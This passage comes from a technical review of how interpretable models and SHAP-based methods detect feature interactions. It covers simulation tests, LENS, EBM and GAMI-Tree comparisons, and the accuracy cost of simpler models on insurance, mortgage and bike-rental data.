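
The main comparison has other weaknesses. Two models can predict the same class with probabilities of 51% and 99%, in which case their explanations could reasonably differ. Logistic regression was also somewhat less accurate, at 79% against 82% to 83% for the ensembles. SHAP values are normally in log-odds for XGBoost but in probabilities for a random forest, which may explain some of the disagreement between ensembles.

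Still, the study is a useful warning that an explanation can describe an accurate model faithfully without telling us which features matter in the data. Building a readable model does not avoid this problem, since logistic regression is very readable and its explanation differed from the others.

Thackshanaramana suggests checking several models and averaging their rank correlations for each case. When four models had an average above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. An analyst could do the same for interactions by checking whether a pair appears in several kinds of models. These should not all be tree ensembles, which may agree only because they share the same biases.

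### Claims about the model and claims about the data

Someone who computes interventional interaction values can fairly claim to describe the model, including its behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, which can matter. If a faulty cuff records −2 instead of 2 for the second blood pressure reading, a model that computes $x_1x_2$ will change its prediction from 4 to −4, while one that computes $x_1^2$ will still predict 4. An audit based only on realistic patients would miss this difference between the models.

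The observational rule supports claims about how much information each feature carries about the model's prediction in this population. A negative interaction may mean only that two features carry the same information, so we can't conclude from it that the model combines them. Path-dependent values are harder to defend as evidence for either kind of claim when features are correlated, but they are still a quick way to find pairs worth checking with background data.

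The builder of an EBM can say exactly which pairs the model contains and what each one does, but needs further evidence to say that those pairs interact in the data. The builder can retrain the model without a pair and compare accuracy on new cases. If accuracy clearly falls, the retrained model's main effects and remaining pairs could not replace the interaction. If accuracy stays the same, the model can predict equally well without the interaction, but the interaction may still exist. When the pair is two nearly identical blood pressure readings, the builder can only find out by finding patients whose readings differ.

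## Tests on known interactions and the accuracy cost of simpler models

With data on real patients or loans, nobody knows for certain which features interact, so nobody can check an explanation against the right answer. Simulated data solve this problem because the researcher writes the function that generates the outcomes. They also help show whether an error comes from the model or the explanation. If a trained model contains an interaction that the function lacks, a SHAP plot that shows the interaction describes the model correctly, and the error is in the model.

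### False interactions in a linear simulation

The simplest test uses data with no interactions. The original version of SHAP's *Fitting a Linear Simulation with XGBoost*, a worked example from the library's documentation, simulates 10,000 cases in which the outcome is a weighted sum of ten independent features, with no noise. It uses 5,625 of these cases for training.

As expected, the dependence plots of an XGBoost model made of stumps have no vertical spread. With trees of depth 3, the plot for the most important feature spreads out, and colouring the dots by a second feature gives what looks like a consistent pattern. The pattern is even clearer in the SHAP interaction values for the two features, although their true interaction is zero.

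The same pattern appears in the interaction values for newly generated cases, so the model really contains the interaction and SHAP reports it correctly. But the pattern seems to go away when the model is retrained on five bootstrap samples (random resamples of the original data). The retrained models also had a lower learning rate and different sampling settings, so the new samples may not be the only reason.

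Even data without noise can produce a false interaction because a tree's two branches almost never treat a second feature in exactly the same way, as Boulesteix and colleagues point out. Adding up hundreds of trees reduces these differences but does not remove them.

SHAP's current version of the example leaves out the false interaction. According to its text, the deeper model fits the linear function much better, but in the printed results its typical error on held-out cases is higher, at 0.215 compared with 0.137 for the stumps. The text still gives the deeper trees' depth as 3, but the code no longer sets a depth, so XGBoost uses its default of 6. The deeper trees were also trained on smaller random samples, so depth is not the only difference, but the result shows that a model able to learn interactions does not always predict better.

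### Checking an interaction with a second model

Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, turn retraining into a formal test called LENS. It splits the data into three parts and trains one model on each of the first two, using the same algorithm. For each pair of features, it computes a grid of joint partial dependences in the first model and removes the row and column averages, which leaves a table $r_1$ containing only the interaction. It does the same for the second model, with the third part of the data supplying the other features' values, to get a table $r_2$. The share of the first model's interaction that the second reproduces is

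$$\theta = \frac{\langle r_1, r_2 \rangle}{\langle r_1, r_1 \rangle},$$

where the angle brackets stand for the weighted average of the cell-by-cell products. If both models learned the same pattern, $\theta$ is 1. If the second model learned nothing like it, $\theta$ is close to 0.

In French motor insurance data, the strongest interaction in the first model was between a vehicle's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, so an analyst who kept the five strongest pairs would have included it, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it.

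LENS also requires the reproduced interaction to exceed a minimum size, because $\theta$ could be high when both models share only a faint pattern that comes from the algorithm itself. The interaction must be significantly larger than 2% of the spread of the model's predictions, and larger than a quarter of both the pair's own strength and the typical strength of all pairs. LENS then corrects for the number of pairs tested.

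On ten simulated functions, LENS with XGBoost found 91% of the interactions that moved predictions by at least 2% of their spread, with no false pairs. DIAMOND, a rival test that needs a model of how the features are distributed, found 45%. These figures come from the designers of LENS, who chose the 2% cutoff for which interactions matter. The same cutoff is one of the thresholds built into LENS, so the comparison somewhat favours it. LENS also leaves less data for training each model, which could be a serious drawback in a small medical study.

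A second model is a weaker check when features are correlated, because if trees tend to use one feature in place of another, both models may learn the same substitute. Gao and Sun define a real interaction as one that the algorithm learns again from independent data, and they accept that it may involve a different pair of features from the one in the true function.

### Which scores find planted pairs

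Gao and Sun also compared several scores on the same trained XGBoost models, so any difference must come from the scores. They measured the share of true pairs that each score ranked in its top 15. The share was 87% for SHAP interaction values and 48% for Friedman's H-statistic. The H-statistic did worse mainly because of its denominator, which can lower the rank of a strong interaction if the two features also have strong main effects. Without the denominator, its share was 88%.

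The more elaborate Shapley calculation therefore had no advantage over a simple measure based on partial dependence, at least for ranking pairs across a whole model. The test also does not penalize false positives. If only eight pairs in a function interact, a list of 15 must include at least seven that don't, however good the score is.

Oh separated errors in the explanations from errors in the models. When he applied his method directly to the simulated functions, it found every interaction and reported no false ones. He then applied it to models trained on data from those functions and checked whether the feature pairs it ranked highest for each prediction truly interacted. Between 86% and 91% did, compared with 91% to 95% for dedicated methods such as SHAP interaction values. Since Oh's method made no mistakes on the functions, most of its mistakes on the trained models probably reflect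 what the models had learned.

### Pairs that an EBM misses

Models with visible terms are tested differently, by checking whether they select the planted pairs. When Hu and colleagues introduced GAMI-Tree in 2022, they compared it with the EBM and with GAMI-Net, a similar model built from neural networks. They simulated 30 features, of which only ten affected the outcome. Of the other 20, ten were correlated with the first ten in half of the tests, and ten were independent of both groups. The datasets had 50,000 or 500,000 cases.

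When the features were uncorrelated, the EBM found all the planted pairs. With a correlation of 0.5, it missed two of eight pairs in one function and two of four in another, while GAMI-Tree found them all. For the function with eight pairs, the EBM missed the same two even with 500,000 cases.

The EBM missed the two weaker interactions in that function because the features were correlated. Main effects had already absorbed part of these interactions, which made them harder to detect. False pairs of correlated features also resembled the six stronger interactions and filled places on the list. GAMI-Tree missed the same two pairs in its first round. By the second round, its model already included the six stronger interactions, so the false pairs no longer explained anything more and the two missing pairs ranked at the top.

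In the function with four pairs, the EBM missed two wave-shaped interactions, including $\sin(\pi x_5)\sin(\pi x_6)$. Their sign alternates across the grid like the colours of a chessboard. FAST cuts each feature only once, which divides the grid into four quadrants, and the positive and negative squares largely cancel out within each quadrant. Hu and colleagues chose this function because they expected FAST to struggle with it, so the result shows that the weakness exists but not how often it matters.

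The EBM's list was set at ten pairs for both functions, so even a perfect ranking would have included two false pairs in one case and six in the other. The actual lists included four and eight. For another function with 45 interactions, all the readable models were set to look for 45 pairs, but an analyst with real data would not know that number.

The EBM also learned a U-shaped main effect for a feature that did not affect the outcome but was correlated with features that did. GAMI-Tree learned the same curve in its first round and the opposite curve in its second, so the two cancelled.

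### A three-way and a seven-way checkerboard

Interactions among many features are harder to measure even when the function is known exactly. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, which divides each feature's range into equal segments and alternates between 0 and 1 in neighbouring cells. A three-dimensional board contains a single three-way interaction, with no main effects or pairwise interactions, and a seven-dimensional board contains a single seven-way interaction.

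They computed interventional n-Shapley values directly from the function, without training a model, using ten features and between 100 and 1,000,000 reference rows. With too few rows, both boards showed false main effects and false interactions among small groups of features. On the three-way board, these false effects vanished and the estimate became precise as the number of rows grew. On the seven-way board, the calculation reliably detected the large interaction but could not measure it precisely with a reasonable number of rows.

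A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a board has equal numbers of zeros and ones, so its one real term has a size of 0.5. With 10,000 reference rows, the sizes of the false terms add up to about 0.04 on the three-way board and about 1.9 on the seven-way board, nearly four times the size of the real term. The total is larger with seven features because they form 126 smaller groups, compared with six for three features, and the term for a group of six combines 64 averages, each with its own sampling error. Even with a million rows, the seven-way total would be about 0.19.

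The same errors can affect exact algorithms for trees, since they also average over a reference sample.

### Why greedy trees can miss an exclusive-or

A tree ensemble can also miss an interaction completely. Suppose an outcome is 1 for patients with exactly one of two symptoms, fever or cough, and 0 for everyone else. This pattern is called exclusive-or. If the four combinations are equally common, half of the patients with a fever have an outcome of 1, and so do half of those without. A split on fever alone therefore doesn't improve the predictions, and neither does a split on cough alone. Yet a tree that splits on fever and then on cough predicts every outcome correctly.

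Most tree algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose each split for its immediate benefit alone. In a finite sample, chance gives almost every split some small benefit, so luck determines whether the tree splits first on fever, cough or an irrelevant feature. With 98 irrelevant yes/no features, a tree will start with fever or cough only about once in 50 attempts. A tree of depth 2 that starts with anything else cannot learn the pattern.

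Boosting builds many trees, so it has many chances to find this interaction, but training often stops when accuracy on held-out data has not improved for a while. If each tree uses a fresh random sample and training stops after 20 trees without improvement, a model with trees of depth 2 would miss the interaction about two thirds of the time. Deeper trees have more chances, because a useful split on fever can come further down.

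If the model has not learned the interaction, no post-hoc method can recover it. The SHAP values, interaction values and functional decomposition will all correctly show that the model does not combine fever and cough. The only sign of the missed interaction is poor accuracy, which could equally mean that the outcome is hard to predict.

An EBM does better on this example because FAST cuts both features at once. The four resulting quadrants match the four combinations of symptoms, so FAST would rank the pair first. The EBM loses this advantage on a three-feature version of the pattern, as it did on the product $x_1x_2x_3$.

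A perfect exclusive-or is probably rare in real data because it depends on an exact balance. If half of the patients have a fever and 70% have a cough, regardless of fever, the outcome is 1 for 30% of patients with a fever and 70% of those without. The first split on fever then explains 16% of the variance, and a greedy tree will find it easily.

### Searching for interactions between genes

Genetics offers a practical test of these methods because genes can interact (epistasis) even when some of them have little or no effect alone. *Applying gradient tree boosting to QTL mapping with Shapley additive explanations* describes simulated crosses between two parents, in which the task was to find the genome regions that affect a trait. XGBoost with SHAP was about as accurate as conventional methods at finding main effects, and more accurate at finding interactions. One of its two scores for main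 effects gave slightly more false positives when the interacting regions had no main effects.

Conventional tools are a weak baseline in these tests. *Turning heterogeneity of statistical epistasis networks to an advantage* reports a simulation with four planted two-way interactions, in which three standard tools each ranked only two of them among their top 15 pairs. Another tool, run without adjusting for main effects, found two pairs of variants that belonged to a planted three-way interaction. Both pairs included the one variant that also had a main effect, so the tool may have detected that effect rather than the interaction.

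Results from real organisms are less encouraging. *Predictive models of the genetic bases underlying budding yeast fitness* trained models to predict how well yeast grows in different conditions, then compared the gene pairs with the largest SHAP interaction values with interactions that laboratory experiments had already confirmed. The confirmed interactions were not overrepresented among the top pairs, although several of those pairs involved genes with reported interactions.

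This does not necessarily mean that SHAP failed, because some of the experiments exposed yeast to 30 micrograms per millilitre of the fungicide benomyl, while the strains in the models faced 500. Interactions between genes can change with the environment and with the rest of the genome, so the experiments may have been the wrong standard for judging SHAP's results. The yeast study therefore supports using SHAP interaction values to choose candidates for experiments, but not to replace them.

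### The accuracy cost in simulations

Simulations can also measure how much accuracy a model loses when it can use only main effects and pairwise interactions. In 2023, Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison on ten random splits of each dataset and published the average errors, now calling their method GAMI-Lin-T. The table gives the mean squared error on held-out data for datasets of 50,000 cases. The noise in the outcomes has a variance of 0.25, so no model can have an expected error below 0.25.

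| Planted interactions | Correlation | XGBoost | GAMI-Tree | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs | 0 | 0.528 | 0.307 | 0.320 |
| 45 pairs | 0.5 | 0.658 | 0.318 | 0.891 |
| 8 pairs | 0 | 0.396 | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| 8 pairs | 0.5 | 0.456 | 0.275 | 0.413 |
| 4 pairs, two of them waves | 0 | 0.441 | 0.278 | 0.321 |
| 4 pairs, two of them waves | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.286 | 0.505 |
| Pairs and two triples | 0 | 0.497 | 0.603 | 0.685 |
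| Pairs and two triples | 0.5 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.953 |

In the first six rows, the true function has no interactions among more than two features, and GAMI-Tree beats XGBoost every time. XGBoost could represent the same functions, but it has to learn from the data that larger interactions are absent. GAMI-Tree also fits lines instead of steps, which suits these mostly smooth functions. The EBM fits steps, as XGBoost does, and still beats it in all three comparisons with uncorrelated features, so restricting the model to pairs probably helps.

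The EBM does much worse with correlated features, probably because it learns the main effects first and then freezes them, even though they have absorbed parts of the interactions. In the 2022 tests, GAMI-Tree's error on the function with 45 interactions fell from 0.609 after one round of training to 0.317 after further rounds, in which it could correct its main effects. The EBM's limit to pairs does not explain its poor results, since it selected the right pairs for this function and still had the largest error.

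Both tests predate the EBM's current training procedure, but it still freezes the main effects before adding pairs, so the problem may remain.

The restriction reduces accuracy most clearly when the function includes three-way interactions and the features are uncorrelated. With 500,000 cases, XGBoost's error fell to 0.337, while GAMI-Tree's stayed at 0.559 and the EBM's at 0.570. More data would hardly help the latter two, because they are already close to the minimum error for any model without three-way terms. That minimum is roughly 0.55, the sum of the noise variance and the three-way effects' variance of about 0.3.

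When the features are correlated, the result reverses for GAMI-Tree, which had a smaller error than XGBoost even with 500,000 cases (0.337 against 0.386). Main effects and pairwise interactions can then approximate much of the three-way interactions, so GAMI-Tree loses little accuracy by leaving the three-way ones out.

The accuracy gap can also nearly disappear when the outcome is yes or no. In 2022, Hu and colleagues used the same functions to generate such outcomes and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. For the function with triples, uncorrelated features and 500,000 cases, XGBoost scored 0.916, GAMI-Tree 0.915 and the EBM 0.911. A yes/no outcome carries less information about each case, and AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, so two models can have almost the same AUC even if one leaves out a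 substantial interaction.

### The accuracy cost on real data

Supporters of readable models often say that these models lose little or no accuracy in practice. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, "interpretable models do not generally lead to a loss in accuracy". They argue that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data. The claim covers many kinds of readable model besides GA2Ms.

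A recent test comes from car insurance. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, compared ten models on a dataset from ADDACTIS France, the company where two of the three work. They trained each model on 80% of the data, tuned it by cross-validation and tested it on the remaining 20%. These are some of the results from their June 2026 revision, measured by deviance, for which lower is better:

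| Model | Cost of a claim | Frequency of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | 0.7364 | 0.3339 |
| EBM, main effects only | 0.7356 | 0.3337 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.7318 | 0.3336 |
| XGBoost | 0.7332 | 0.3338 |
| GAMboost | 0.7353 | 0.3303 |

The EBM with pairs predicted the cost of a claim slightly better than XGBoost did. All the differences are small, partly because claim costs are hard to predict. Always predicting the average would give a deviance of 0.8029, and even the best model reduced this by only 9%. Adding pairs increased the EBM's improvement over this baseline by about 6%.

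The tuning makes this a less demanding test than it appears. For claim costs, Krúpová and colleagues tried XGBoost with trees of depth 4, 6 and 8, and depth 4 performed best, so a shallower model might have done even better. For claim frequency, the best XGBoost model had trees of depth 2, which limited it to main effects and pairwise interactions. Its tie with the EBM therefore does not show whether interactions among three or more features would have helped, although depth 2 did better than depth 3 in cross-validation.

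GAMboost, another boosting method, predicted claim frequency about 1% better than either model. Its trees had depth 3, and Krúpová and colleagues note that they may interact in complex ways. But it also trained for 5,000 rounds, compared with 100 for XGBoost, so interactions may not explain its better predictions.

The study's significance tests do not settle which model is more accurate. In one test, the EBM with pairs was significantly more accurate than XGBoost for claim costs, but so was the generalized linear model, even though its deviance was higher than XGBoost's. The result for the generalized linear model is hard to reconcile with the table, so the small gap between the EBM and XGBoost is best treated as a tie.

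XGBoost had a small lead on mortgage data. In their 2023 comparison, Hu and colleagues used one million loans and more than 50 features to predict which borrowers would get into serious trouble. The average AUC over ten splits was 0.861 for XGBoost, 0.856 for GAMI-Tree and 0.853 for the EBM, so XGBoost ranked about eight more pairs of loans per thousand correctly than the EBM did. In their 2022 test, which used a single split and fewer features, GAMI-Tree led XGBoost by 0.001. The average of ten splits is better evidence, but the scores varied by about 0.003 between splits.

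The two tests also suggest that comparing models only on their training data can overstate how much accuracy a simpler model loses. In 2022, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.906 on its training data and 0.857 on new loans, while the EBM had 0.865 and 0.855. XGBoost's lead was therefore 0.041 on the training data but only 0.002 on new loans.

Gao and Sun's results on insurance and credit data address the narrower question of how many feature pairs a readable model needs. For French motor insurance, adding the pairs LENS selected to an additive model gave 90% of the improvement from adding every pair. On two credit datasets, LENS selected few pairs, and the model that included them predicted as well as the additive model or slightly better. A short list of pairs can therefore be enough, but these results do not show how much accuracy a deeper ensemble would have gained.

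Models with more interactions do not always predict better. Bordt and von Luxburg measured the average order of the interactions in four kinds of classifier on four datasets. A GAM without interactions predicted fairly well on all four, though on the more complex datasets some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. Nearest-neighbour classifiers contained very high-order interactions but tended to predict worse than the GAM.

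Bike rentals are the clearest real example of simpler models being less accurate. In their 2022 study, Hu and colleagues predicted the logarithm of hourly rentals from 11 features. On held-out data, XGBoost had a mean squared error of 0.099, compared with 0.103 for GAMI-Tree, 0.107 for the EBM (8% higher than XGBoost) and 0.119 for GAMI-Net. XGBoost's advantage is consistent with the three-way interaction between hour, temperature and working day that Hiabu and colleagues found in their bike rental model.

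But the restriction to pairs may not explain the whole gap. The EBM used only ten of the 55 possible pairs, and its training method differs from XGBoost's in other ways. The comparison also used a single split of the data. A cleaner test would be to train XGBoost with depth-2 trees and again with deeper trees, tune both equally well, and compare them on the same held-out cases. If the deeper model still predicted better, that would be good evidence that interactions among three or more features matter for predicting bike rentals.
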